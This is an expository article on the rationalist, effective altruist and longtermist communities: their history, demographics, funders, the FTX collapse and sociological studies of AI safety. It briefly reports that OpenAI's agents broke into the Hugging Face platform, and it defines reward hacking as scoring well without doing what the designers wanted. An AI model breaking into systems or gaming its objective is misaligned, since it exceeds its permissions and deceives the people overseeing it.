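# Rationalism and longtermism as communities: how they are organised, their spiritual side and how critics describe them

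## What the rationalist and longtermist communities are

The rationalist community is a social and intellectual movement that grew up in the late 2000s around a few blogs, chiefly LessWrong. Its members study how human thinking goes wrong and try to make their own more accurate, and many of them worry that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. It comes out of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find out how money and careers can do the most good. The rationalist and longtermist communities share readers, friends, donors and employers. AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI, and people from both communities helped found it, especially the part concerned with catastrophe.

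Outsiders now tend to encounter rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism together, through arguments about AI. *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'*, a post on the American political site Talking Points Memo, introduces the AI safety debate through rationalism and longtermism. *Qu'est-ce que l'altruisme efficace ?* (Puel, 2026) presents effective altruism to French readers as the most influential and least known philosophy of the AI revolution. But the three have separate histories. LessWrong produced a circle of people who liked the same blog, effective altruism began with giving to charity, and longtermism is a philosophical thesis that someone could hold without knowing anyone in either group.

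### The rationalist community

LessWrong's rationalists have a much lower opinion of human reason than the philosophical tradition of the same name, in which Descartes and others looked to reason more than to the senses as the source of knowledge. They drew on psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who documented cognitive biases, the systematic errors people make in judgement and decision-making. *Rationalists*, a critical primer by Kleske (2026), describes a movement that treats human reason as "broken firmware in need of patching". The blogger Aspden (2021) complains that critics who accuse the movement of too much faith in reason are attacking the older philosophy by mistake. The complaint is fair about the name, but people who distrust ordinary reasoning can still be very confident in their own corrected version.

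Members divide rationality into an epistemic part (coming to true beliefs) and an instrumental part (acting to reach one's goals). For beliefs they rely on Bayesian probability, which treats a probability as a measure of one person's uncertainty. A Bayesian can therefore put the chance of nuclear war in the next century at 10 per cent, even though the century cannot be repeated to count how often war breaks out. The figure means that about one in ten of the things they call 10 per cent likely should come true, and they revise it as new evidence arrives.

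The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, started the group blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006. Yudkowsky already had an audience from SL4, a mailing list he had launched in 2001 to discuss superintelligent machines. His blog posts on bias, probability and AI became known as the Sequences, and in early 2009 he used them as the first content of a new community site, LessWrong. (LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong* gives February, while EA Forum's *LessWrong* gives early March.) The site was never large, peaking at a little over 15,000 page views a day. In a 2013 survey, a quarter of its users had found it through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction.

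Around 2013 the main writers gradually left LessWrong. Yudkowsky turned mostly to fiction, and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes under that pen name, started his own blog, Slate Star Codex. By 2015 LessWrong had only a fraction of its earlier activity. Other researchers were also failing to replicate several of the psychological findings behind the early posts. The community survived, and Deku-shrub and Bloom's *Rationalist Movement*, a page on the community's own wiki that dates mostly from 2017, describes Slate Star Codex as the largest single gathering point of a looser network. A full-time team under Oliver Habryka relaunched LessWrong in late 2017, and activity recovered. The team took the name Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021. Alexander's blog has continued since January 2021 as Astral Codex Ten.

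### Effective altruism and its turn to the far future

Effective altruism, by contrast, grew out of a 1972 argument by the philosopher Peter Singer that anyone who would ruin a suit to pull a drowning child out of a pond should also give up luxuries to save children dying of poverty far away. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, took this literally. According to EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, he worked out that one charity could cure a person of blindness for about £24, so an academic who went on living like a student could pay for some 42,000 cures over a career. In November 2009 Ord, the physician Bernadette Young and the philosopher William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the charities they think most cost-effective. Giving What We Can reports that 64 people joined within a year and pledged $21 million between them.

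Other organisations were forming around the same idea. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who came from the finance industry, had set up the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007, and in 2011 MacAskill and Ben Todd started 80,000 Hours, which advises on careers. The movement had no name, and its members had been jokingly calling themselves "super-hardcore do-gooders". On 3 December 2011 seventeen of them voted on what to call a new umbrella charity. They chose the Centre for Effective Altruism, and "effective altruism" became the name of the whole movement.

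In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2019) defines effective altruism as two projects. The first is to work out, with evidence and careful reasoning, how to do the most good with a given unit of resources, where "good" provisionally means everyone's wellbeing counted equally. The second is to act on the answers. Effective altruism, so defined, makes no moral claim and requires no sacrifice. MacAskill says this was deliberate, partly so that people of many moral views could sign up. In a 2017 survey of members that MacAskill cites, however, 56.5 per cent of 1,843 respondents thought of effective altruism as a duty or obligation, while 37.7 per cent saw it as an opportunity.

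The definition leaves open whom to help, and effective altruists' answers have changed. In the first survey of the movement, in 2014, 71 per cent of respondents supported work on global poverty, while 54 per cent supported at least one cause connected with the far future, AI or existential risk. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another disaster that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. Nick Beckstead's thesis on the importance of the far future (2013) and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) drew readers towards these causes. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* found that 42 per cent of respondents had changed their main cause since joining. Of those, 57 per cent had left global poverty and 54 per cent had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risk. Funding shifted more slowly, and in 2022, when the cryptocurrency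 exchange FTX collapsed and the movement lost a major donor, 34.3 per cent of effective altruist funding went to longtermism and existential risk.

### Longtermism, weak and strong

MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in October 2017 because "people interested in existential risk reduction" was clumsy. The original definition was demanding. It held that the most important thing about our actions today is how they affect the very long-run future. MacAskill's 2019 post *'Longtermism'* gave the word a milder meaning. Under the wording settled in a note added in 2021, longtermists consider making the far future go better *a* key moral priority today, and strong longtermists consider it *the* key one. The change was partly tactical, since MacAskill argued that most people would find the weaker view attractive, whereas even supporters of the strong view find it unintuitive.

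Greaves and MacAskill (2021) state the strong view precisely in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They claim that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. They take the far future to begin roughly a hundred years from now.

The argument for longtermism has three steps. First, future people matter morally. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley write in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* that the importance of an event does not depend on when it happens. Second, there may be a great many future people. A mammal species of humanity's age would typically have more than 200,000 years left, and the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion. Third, people alive now can affect them. This step is the hardest to establish, since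 the effects of most actions fade or become impossible to trace. Greaves and MacAskill answer that some states of the world last once they are entered. Extinction is the clearest example, because humanity would not evolve a second time, so even a small change in the probability of extinction has effects that do not fade.

They then quantify this using expected value, which multiplies the size of each possible outcome by its probability. If humanity lasts another million years on Earth, with ten billion lives per century, there will be 10,000 centuries × 10¹⁰ lives = 10¹⁴ future lives, their most cautious estimate. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is then worth 10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁶, or a million lives.

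They compare this with ordinary charity by working out how many lives each dollar saves. Bednets against malaria save a life for about $4,000. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent 1 per cent of such catastrophes. The spending would therefore lower the total risk by 0.001 percentage points, which is worth a billion lives on the cautious estimate of future lives. This is one life per dollar, 4,000 times as many as bednets save. They make similar calculations for pandemics and asteroids, and for larger futures in which people settle space or minds run on computers.

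| Expected lives saved per $100 | 10¹⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10²⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Pandemic preparedness | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Further asteroid detection | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Bednets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The left-hand column, which excludes space settlement and digital minds, deserves more attention than the much larger numbers to its right. In that column, pandemic and asteroid work are both less cost-effective than bednets, so the longtermist case depends on AI alone. Yet the AI estimate has the weakest inputs, and Greaves and MacAskill themselves say that no hard quantitative evidence exists on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. They argue that the margin is large enough to make up for this, since bednets would be more cost-effective only if $1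 billion spent on AI safety lowered the risk by less than one part in 400 million. A sceptic can reply that nobody knows how to tell a reduction of that size from none, or from a slight increase. The figures also date from 2021, when the field was small, and the next billion presumably reduces the risk by less as spending grows.

Some philosophers reject the method as well as the inputs, because it lets tiny probabilities of vast benefits outweigh any certain good. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their argument may depend on how they treat very small probabilities. In a 2020 reply to an earlier version of their paper, Vaden Masrani read strong longtermism as an instruction to ignore what happens in the next 100 to 1,000 years. Accepting the thesis also does not necessarily mean reorganising society around it. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney argue that the standard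 arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, and they leave open whether a more expansive form is true.

### Who is inside

The rationalist and effective altruist communities have overlapped heavily from the start. Members of both like explicit probabilities, and many in each fear AI. Still, it is easy to find people who belong to only one.

A donor who gives a tenth of their income to buy bednets and regards any forecast about the next million years as worthless is practising effective altruism by MacAskill's definition, but is not a longtermist. Such a donor is not unusual in the movement. In one of its surveys, 46 per cent of respondents agreed with the strong thesis that impact on the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good, and 37 per cent disagreed. In the 2024 survey, according to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism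 community members prioritize?*, at least half of respondents wanted significant resources for each cause on the list.

A LessWrong reader may use the site to make better decisions at work and give nothing to anyone. Instrumental rationality is about reaching one's goals, including selfish ones. The community also has the term "rationalist-adjacent", which one definition quoted by Deku-shrub and Bloom applies to people who share few or none of the community's positions but enjoy the parties and the blog posts.

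The AI safety researcher who disowns both labels is the hardest of these cases to classify. Such a researcher needs no view about distant generations. If AI has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone within a few decades, protecting people alive today is reason enough to work on it, a point MacAskill's post makes about existential risk in general. The concern is also not unique to these communities. Alan Turing and I. J. Good wrote about the dangers or the decisive importance of machine intelligence decades before LessWrong, and Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey of 352 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 per cent. But a researcher who disowns the labels may still have first read about the problem on LessWrong and may draw a salary from an effective altruist foundation, so their connections would place them inside the communities even though their beliefs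 would not.

People disagree about which test to use. Asking people what they call themselves works badly, since, as Aspden writes, "Like most rationalists, I do not identify as a rationalist." Scott Alexander's 2016 essay *The Ideology Is Not The Movement* proposes a test of association. It describes rationalists as people who met through LessWrong and went on to befriend, employ and date one another. In its account, Yudkowsky's Sequences were the flag they gathered round, and no belief is a condition of membership. Plenty of rationalists are not transhumanists, and nearly everyone, rationalist or not, accepts that Bayesian statistics has its uses. This is a persuasive account of how such groups form, but it is also convenient for a member, because it makes any belief a critic objects to optional. Alexander does, however, go on to list utilitarianism and reductionism among the group's shared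 assumptions.

Others define the community by its influence, which makes it far bigger. The newsletter Slow Boring counts Ord's *The Precipice* and Philip Tetlock's *Superforecasting* as part of the rationalist world. Kleske traces OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind to the subculture. Torres (2026), a prominent critic, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" in a hostile piece, *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*. By contrast, David Moss estimated that in 2019 there were 2,315 highly engaged effective altruists and between 4,700 and 10,000 people in the effective altruism community as a whole.

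"The community" can mean a few thousand people who go to the same conferences, or it can include a set of companies at the frontier of AI, and a claim can be true of one and false of the other. Critics can count Anthropic when they argue that the community is powerful and a few group houses in Berkeley when they argue that it is strange, while defenders can disown both. Questions about ritual, private life or pressure on members concern the people who take part in the forums, meetups and shared houses. Questions about policy also concern people whom the ideas or the grants have reached, and we can learn little about this wider group from how the participants live.

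## Members, meeting places and money

Most of what is known about participants comes from surveys that the communities run on themselves. Rethink Priorities carried out the latest full survey of effective altruism, the 2024 EA Survey. The rationalists have two recent surveys, a small unofficial census of LessWrong users from 2024 and a much larger survey of Astral Codex Ten readers from early 2025. LessWrong users held another census in December 2025, but *Surveys*, the site's index of such work, lists no results for it in entries up to February 2026.

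### Who answers the surveys

| 2024 surveys | Effective altruists | LessWrong users |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,078 | 279 |
| Median age | 31 | 31 |
| Men | 69% | 81% |
| Women | 26% | 12% |
| White | 75% | 78% (non-Hispanic) |
| Education | About 30% of those who named a university had attended one in the world's top 25 | 70% have at least a bachelor's degree |
| Politics | 70% left or centre-left, 12% centre, 7% libertarian, 5% right or centre-right | 36% liberal, 28% libertarian, 18% social democrat, 5% conservative |
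| Religion | Not asked in 2024 | 89% atheist or agnostic |

The two groups are similar in age and ethnicity, but the share of women is more than twice as high among the effective altruists, and the share of libertarians is almost four times as high on LessWrong. More than half of the LessWrong respondents work or study in computing. A quarter of the effective altruists are vegan. The effective altruists are not mainly students now and may never have been. Their median age was 25 in 2014, and undergraduates fell from 18 per cent of respondents in 2020 to 9 per cent in 2024. A large majority had no religion in earlier years, but the organisers left the question out in 2024 to save space.

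These figures have begun to appear in political coverage. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) uses them to explain why the movement is easy to caricature as elitist. The article credits the survey to the EA Forum, which is only where Rethink Priorities posted the results.

No list of effective altruists exists, so nobody can draw a random sample of them. Rethink Priorities instead circulates an open link to the EA Survey through the movement's own channels. *Please take the EA Survey 2024* invited anyone "at all engaged with the EA community, however loosely". In 2020, according to Rethink Priorities' *Demographics*, 23 per cent of respondents came through the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, 20 per cent through the EA Forum and 15 per cent through local groups. People who rarely look at any of these are less likely to see the survey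 or complete it, so the results probably overstate how committed the average member is.

The LessWrong census has the same problem, but worse. Twenty-seven per cent of respondents said they had written a post that reached the front page, and the organiser refused to believe this was true of users in general. Only 66 of the 279 respondents gave an IQ score. These scores averaged 137, but people with high scores had the most reason to answer.

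However, self-selection is unlikely to explain the shortage of women. Even if women were only half as likely as men to fill in the forms, men would still make up about 57 per cent of the men and women in effective altruism and 78 per cent on LessWrong.

Astral Codex Ten's survey had 5,975 respondents, so it is harder to dismiss as too small. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* (Screwtape, 2025) found them younger than the American public and far more likely to be men. Screwtape, who runs the LessWrong census and helps to organise meetups, treats these readers as a reasonable stand-in for the rationalist community, although many of them may simply like the blog. Respondents also differ from the people who write the comments, so judging the community by its comment threads could be badly misleading. Scott Alexander's *ACX Survey Results 2025* describes threads full of demands for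 tougher sentencing, yet 86 per cent of respondents wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter.

### Where they meet

LessWrong and the EA Forum run on shared software. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and writers earn karma from those votes. Votes from people with a lot of karma count for more than a newcomer's, and readers can mark whether they agree with a comment separately from whether they think it is good. The system moves careful work up the page and poor work down. It also gives people the community has already rewarded the most control over what newcomers see, a problem that the separate agreement vote only partly fixes.

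The EA Forum and LessWrong have fairly small audiences. The EA Forum had about 4,500 monthly users in 2023, according to *Data from the 2023 EA Forum user survey*. The median respondent to the LessWrong census spends ten minutes a day on that site. Many members only read. Of the census respondents, 65 per cent had never been to a LessWrong meetup and 16 per cent went regularly. About 23 per cent had attended a Secular Solstice, the community's winter ceremony. About 13 per cent had found a job or an employee through the community, and 9 per cent had been in a relationship with someone they met there.

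Members' lives overlap much more in Berkeley and the rest of the San Francisco Bay Area, where rationalists rent large houses together. These group houses put up visitors, host dinners and help residents afford to work on badly paid projects. A newcomer can arrive knowing nobody and have friends within a week. But a housemate may also be a colleague, an ex-partner or the person assessing one's grant application, so someone who falls out with the group can lose their home and professional network at the same time. A few abusive groups grew up in this part of the community. Group houses are much rarer than press coverage suggests, since only 19 per cent of LessWrong survey respondents lived with roommates of any kind.

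The Berkeley scene gained a campus in 2022. Lightcone Infrastructure, the team behind the website LessWrong, bought a former hotel, the Rose Garden Inn, for about $16.5 million with a loan from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Lightcone renovated it as Lighthaven, a group of houses around a garden, with bedrooms and many small spaces for conversation. It rents the site to conferences and research programmes, and holds its own festival there, LessOnline, for bloggers and their readers.

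The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) tried to turn the blog posts into a course. Anna Salamon, Julia Galef and others founded it in 2012 to teach reasoning techniques at residential workshops lasting about four days. In one technique, goal-factoring, people list the goals that a habit serves and look for better ways to meet each one. In the 2024 census, 37 per cent of people who had been to CFAR felt very comfortable using it, compared with 11 per cent of everyone else. This is weak evidence that the workshops work, because only 19 of those who answered had attended, they rated themselves, and people who already liked such techniques were presumably keener to go. By then CFAR had become so quiet that many respondents thought it had closed.

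Effective altruism has a more conventional structure. The Centre for Effective Altruism supports local and university groups, runs the EA Global conferences and helps volunteers organise smaller regional ones. People apply to attend EA Global and spend much of their time there in prearranged one-to-one meetings, often about careers. 80,000 Hours publishes career guides, advises people individually and runs a job board, all for free. In 2025 it announced that it would focus on the risks of advanced AI.

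### From a reading group to a job

A computer science student might enter the community through a university group's introductory course. A few students read set texts each week, often for eight weeks, and discuss them with a facilitator who is only slightly older. The facilitator encourages the keenest students to apply for a conference, where they meet people who do the work for a living. An adviser at 80,000 Hours then suggests ways to test whether research suits them.

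The next step is usually a part-time project with a mentor through a scheme such as SPAR, which the organisation Kairos runs remotely. The step after that is a full-time programme such as MATS, which brings trainees to Berkeley for several months, pays them and pairs them with established researchers. A trainee who does well may get an offer from a nonprofit such as Redwood Research or from the safety team of an AI company. A parallel set of fellowships leads into government.

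One foundation, Coefficient Giving, helps to pay for much of this route, so a young researcher can go from a first reading group to a salary entirely within groups it supports. Kairos has announced $50 million from the foundation for two years of work. Redwood Research, which investigated how OpenAI's agents came to break into the AI platform Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

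A minority of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey said that full-time work on an important cause was their main way of doing good: 42 per cent of the highly engaged and 12 per cent of the less engaged. The less engaged were more likely to give money.

### Who pays

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It researches causes and makes grants, mostly with the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Their foundation is Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed more than $1 billion in 2025, over 50 per cent more than in 2024.

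In late 2024 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that Good Ventures supplied more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety, not counting what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Giving in effective altruism as a whole is also concentrated. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* puts the number of donors at about 86,000 in 2025, up from 69,000 a year earlier, but Coefficient Giving and GiveWell accounted for around 80 per cent of the money.

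Much of that money has nothing to do with AI. By the same rough estimate, about half goes to global health and 30 per cent to reducing catastrophic risks, up from 20 per cent in 2024. Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures would put $4.5 billion into GiveWell's recommendations over three years, including $2 billion to expand its malaria grants. Spending this much on malaria is hard to reconcile with descriptions of the foundation as a longtermist lobby.

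AI safety has other large donors. Tallinn gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* also lists Longview Philanthropy, the Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures among the grantmakers for AI or pandemic risks. Another funder was active for most of 2022 and looked as though it might outspend them all.

### The rise and collapse of the FTX Future Fund

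Sam Bankman-Fried met MacAskill as a student and took up earning to give, which means choosing a lucrative career in order to donate the money. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, made him a billionaire. In February 2022 its charitable arm opened the Future Fund, run by Nick Beckstead, to spend at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, on improving the long-term future. By the end of June the fund had committed about $132 million, partly by letting dozens of people in the community hand out its money on their own judgement.

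In November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and the company could not pay them because Bankman-Fried's trading firm had been using the money. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Some grantees never received what the fund had promised them. Others had to negotiate with the bankruptcy estate over money they had already received, and the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism agreed to return almost $27 million. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and the judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

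Rethink Priorities was running its 2022 survey when FTX collapsed, and added questions about it. According to *FTX community response survey results*, 1,312 people answered them, 1,012 through the main survey and 300 through a separate form. Most still trusted the movement's organisations, but over 30 per cent had substantially lost trust in its public figures or leaders. People who had already left in disgust were probably the least likely to respond, so the true loss of trust may have been greater. A follow-up survey a year later, which Longterm Wiki summarises, again found lower satisfaction with the community.

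The number of people who left is harder to establish. The EA Survey had 3,567 respondents in 2022 and 2,078 in 2024, a fall of 42 per cent, but some of that fall may have had nothing to do with the scandal. Left-wing members were no more likely than centrists to drop out between surveys, according to the researchers, who checked after a reader suggested that the drop in the left-wing share meant those members had left. About a quarter of the left-wing members who answered both surveys had moved to the centre-left. Earning to give became more popular despite the scandal, with the share of respondents who named it as their main career strategy rising from 10 to 15 per cent. By 2025 the Centre for Effective Altruism was reporting growth again, with 25 per cent more people engaged in its programmes, according to *CEA is growing again*.

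Funding for the movement as a whole also held up, although Jacco's *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* at first reported a steady decline in grants since 2022. Commenters objected that Open Philanthropy's public database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks, and that GiveWell expected to give far more than the figures showed. Jacco added the missing data and withdrew the conclusion, but warned that the fuller totals were hard to compare with earlier years. The collapse of FTX mainly removed the prospect of a second giant donor, and many organisations became more dependent on the existing one.

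### Money and dissent

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published a paper criticising the study of existential risk in 2021. Afterwards, but before FTX fell, they said that senior scholars had privately warned them that they could lose funding if they criticised leading effective altruists. They did not know whether this fear was justified, but argued that it did harm either way. This seems right, since a researcher who expects to lose a grant will keep quiet whether or not the funder would have minded. In January 2023 a group of about ten effective altruists anonymously published a long critique of the movement, including its reliance on a few rich donors.

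Some critics do speak openly, many of them on forums that the same donors have helped to fund. In 2023 Open Philanthropy also offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its views on AI risk. But such prizes do little to help people who want to criticise the funder's own conduct.

The funder's power was clearest in 2024, when Good Ventures stopped funding several areas, including the rationalist community, which affected Lightcone and CFAR among others. Moskovitz explained on the EA Forum that grants take attention and energy and can harm a donor's reputation, as well as costing money. A donor is entitled to make that judgement, and it need not be read as punishment for dissent. But the grantees lost their main source of support because one couple was reluctant to be associated with them. Lightcone turned to Tallinn and to its own readers, and 18 per cent of respondents to that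 year's LessWrong census had donated to it at some point.

In the longer term, the foundation aims to bring in more donors. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving partly to signal this, and says that money from sources other than Good Ventures more than doubled in 2025. Much larger sums may follow. Anthropic went public in autumn 2026, and KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5 per cent of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity. Stan writes that a further $40 billion a year depends on two stock-market listings.

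This would make the field less dependent on one foundation but tie it more closely to one industry. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80 per cent of their value within two years, and suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI. One person Chen consulted thought the chance of such a crash was at least 10 per cent. A boom would create a different problem, because researchers who assess Anthropic's models could end up being funded by Anthropic shares. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it would immediately donate any equity it received from its investments in AI and biosecurity companies. Its donors can still hold their own stakes.

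## The sociologists' description: an epistemic community

The forums, training programmes and funders that connect these communities also affect what their members believe about AI. Researchers who study this influence often use the term "epistemic community", which in political science means a network of people who share values, causal beliefs and tests of knowledge and seek to shape policy. The term is neutral, since members of an epistemic community can share mistaken beliefs.

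### What makes an epistemic community

The standard definition comes from Haas's *Introduction* (1992), which opens a journal issue on how experts influence international agreements. Members of an epistemic community are professionals whose recognised expertise in some domain gives them a claim to authority on questions that policymakers need answered. They may come from different disciplines, but they share four things, illustrated here by the protection of the ozone layer, one of the cases in the same issue. They share values, which give them a reason to act (people should not suffer avoidable skin cancers). They share causal beliefs, which connect policies to outcomes (certain industrial gases destroy ozone, so a ban would let the layer recover). They share notions of validity, or tests for deciding which claims to accept (atmospheric measurements and chemical models). Finally, they share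 a policy enterprise, a set of practices aimed at the problem (advising governments on a treaty).

Such groups gain influence when politicians are uncertain. Ministers who do not understand a technical problem cannot tell which policy would serve the country's interests, so they turn to specialists. Haas stresses that specialists supply an interpretation of the facts, shaped by their wider worldview. If they then take jobs in ministries and international bodies, their influence can become permanent. It still depends on who holds power, and one study in the same issue found that agreement among economists after the Second World War affected policy only in areas away from political conflict. Some critics think that even this account separates knowledge from power too sharply. Powerbase's *Epistemic community* cites such an objection from James Sebenius, and adds that the approach does not explain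 why politicians listen to one group of experts rather than another, which is a serious objection in a field with one dominant donor.

Unlike an interest group, an epistemic community would lose its reason to give the same advice if its causal beliefs turned out to be false. An association of oil companies will probably go on lobbying after its scientific claims turn out to be false, because its members still have the same interests. A profession is different again, because its members share training and methods but need not want the same policies. Economists, for example, work for both trade unions and banks. A social movement relies on numbers and doesn't require expertise from the people who join its marches. AI safety has a protest wing, which includes the group PauseAI, but *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, describes a technical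 community that warned of the danger before building a broad coalition.

The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, who compared how particle physicists and molecular biologists work, introduced the related term "epistemic culture". It means the practices, tools and social arrangements through which researchers in a field decide what they know.

### Four places where beliefs gain standing

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton applied both ideas to AI safety in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in the journal First Monday in 2024. They argue that the overlapping communities around effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single "AI safety epistemic community". In a qualitative analysis of four sites, they looked for the social, intellectual and organisational practices that build and sustain this community. The sites were forums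 and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

Their definition is looser than Haas's because it requires shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, but not recognised expertise. They chose not to study neighbouring groups in depth, such as the AI ethics researchers who work on present-day harms, so they cannot show that the practices they describe are unusual.

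New ideas often enter the community as forum posts. Moderators on LessWrong check every newcomer's first contribution against the site's standards, according to *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of the site's discussions of AI risk. Weighted votes then determine how prominent a post becomes. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot, admits only people who have earned the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment research is not enough to qualify. An argument that does well in this system has persuaded people who already had standing there. Their approval is some evidence that the argument is good, because many of them are demanding readers, but few of them are hostile outsiders.

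Career advice then spreads the community's ideas to people who will act on them. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a student who follows the usual route from a campus group into an AI company, and only later realises how much influence this one community has in industry, universities and government. Some members worry about the same process. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that people in reading groups may skim the texts and accept the conclusions without understanding the arguments. *How avoiding drastic career changes could support EA* recommends that leaders help newcomers learn to trust their own reasoning before guiding them into a new field.

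The best evidence that this process works comes from an advocate of expanding it. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of Coefficient Giving's staff, cites the foundation's own surveys as evidence that past programmes had large and predictable effects on people now working on AI safety. Running such programmes has become a career in itself, and 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* describes the jobs available.

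**Forecasting.** A forecaster turns a belief into a number, such as a date for human-level AI or a probability of catastrophe. Other people average the number with their own, cite it or put it into a model. It then reaches people choosing a career or writing a policy, often without the doubts that came with it. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence, became the subject of the first video on a new 80,000 Hours channel. Some effective altruists objected that the model behind its dates made rough guesses look rigorous. Dated predictions have an advantage over vague warnings because they can be publicly proved wrong. This advantage is smallest for predictions of extinction, because nobody would survive to confirm a correct one.

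Researchers can also restate a philosophical worry as an engineering problem. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes how this happened with the concerns of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) set out five technical problems, including reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. A researcher can work on reward hacking without accepting any argument about extinction. This made it much easier for AI safety to enter ordinary computer science. But *Mind the Gap!* analysed more than 6,000 papers and found that safety and ethics researchers still worked mostly within their own groups, with only fragile links between the two.

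Funders have also run prize competitions that paid outsiders to challenge their beliefs. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, FTX's charitable fund admitted that its interest in AI rested on difficult judgement calls that others had not examined enough, and said that changing its mind could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reports that the contest drew 135 essays. Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its account of a tournament on existential risk. These contests rewarded disagreement, but the funder chose the questions and decided which answers were good, so an argument gained standing by impressing the people who already controlled the money.

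Others have drawn harsher conclusions from this research than the paper's description of practices can support. The hosts of a podcast, *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, say that in Ahmed's view a "spiral of reproduced urgency" props up the community. The First Monday issue in which the paper appeared was itself a critical project. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, reports that its editors argued that a small group of industrialists limits what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications. Members of a community may well keep renewing one another's sense of urgency, but people facing a real emergency would do the same, so one has to examine the danger itself to tell the two apart.

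### How outsiders became experts

*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) draws on a much larger set of interviews, 217 in total. It combines three originally separate studies, on neglected tropical diseases (55 interviews), meat grown from animal cells (76), and transhumanism, existential risk and effective altruism (46), and adds 5, 20 and 15 interviews to them respectively. Many of the interviewees were scientists or officials rather than effective altruists, so the study includes outside views that surveys of members lack. However, most of the interviews on AI predate ChatGPT and describe a smaller and poorer field than today's.

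Taillandier and colleagues use the term "metric work" for building the measures, categories and rankings that let donors compare causes. Effective altruists typically rank causes by their importance, their tractability (how far extra effort would help) and their neglectedness. Someone has to decide what these neutral-sounding criteria mean. Campaigners had called certain tropical diseases "neglected" because HIV, tuberculosis and malaria received more attention. Max Dalton, who later directed the Centre for Effective Altruism, put those three diseases back into the category because they were still underfunded. He had studied philosophy, politics and economics and had never worked on tropical diseases. His redefinition helped Giving What We Can justify its charity rankings and challenged the specialists' view of what counted as neglect.

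Effective altruists often acknowledged the weaknesses of such numbers. Giving What We Can revised its estimate for deworming in 2012 after errors were found in the underlying figures, and one donor told the researchers that expected values under longtermism were "kind of like magic numbers". Animal Charity Evaluators, which ranks animal charities, called its own calculation for a cultured-meat charity too speculative. It also thought competitive products were 10 to 70 years away, whereas an advocacy group had projected about a decade. It still recommended both organisations. One scientist in the field complained of dogmatic thinking and a lack of humility among effective altruists, but welcomed their money.

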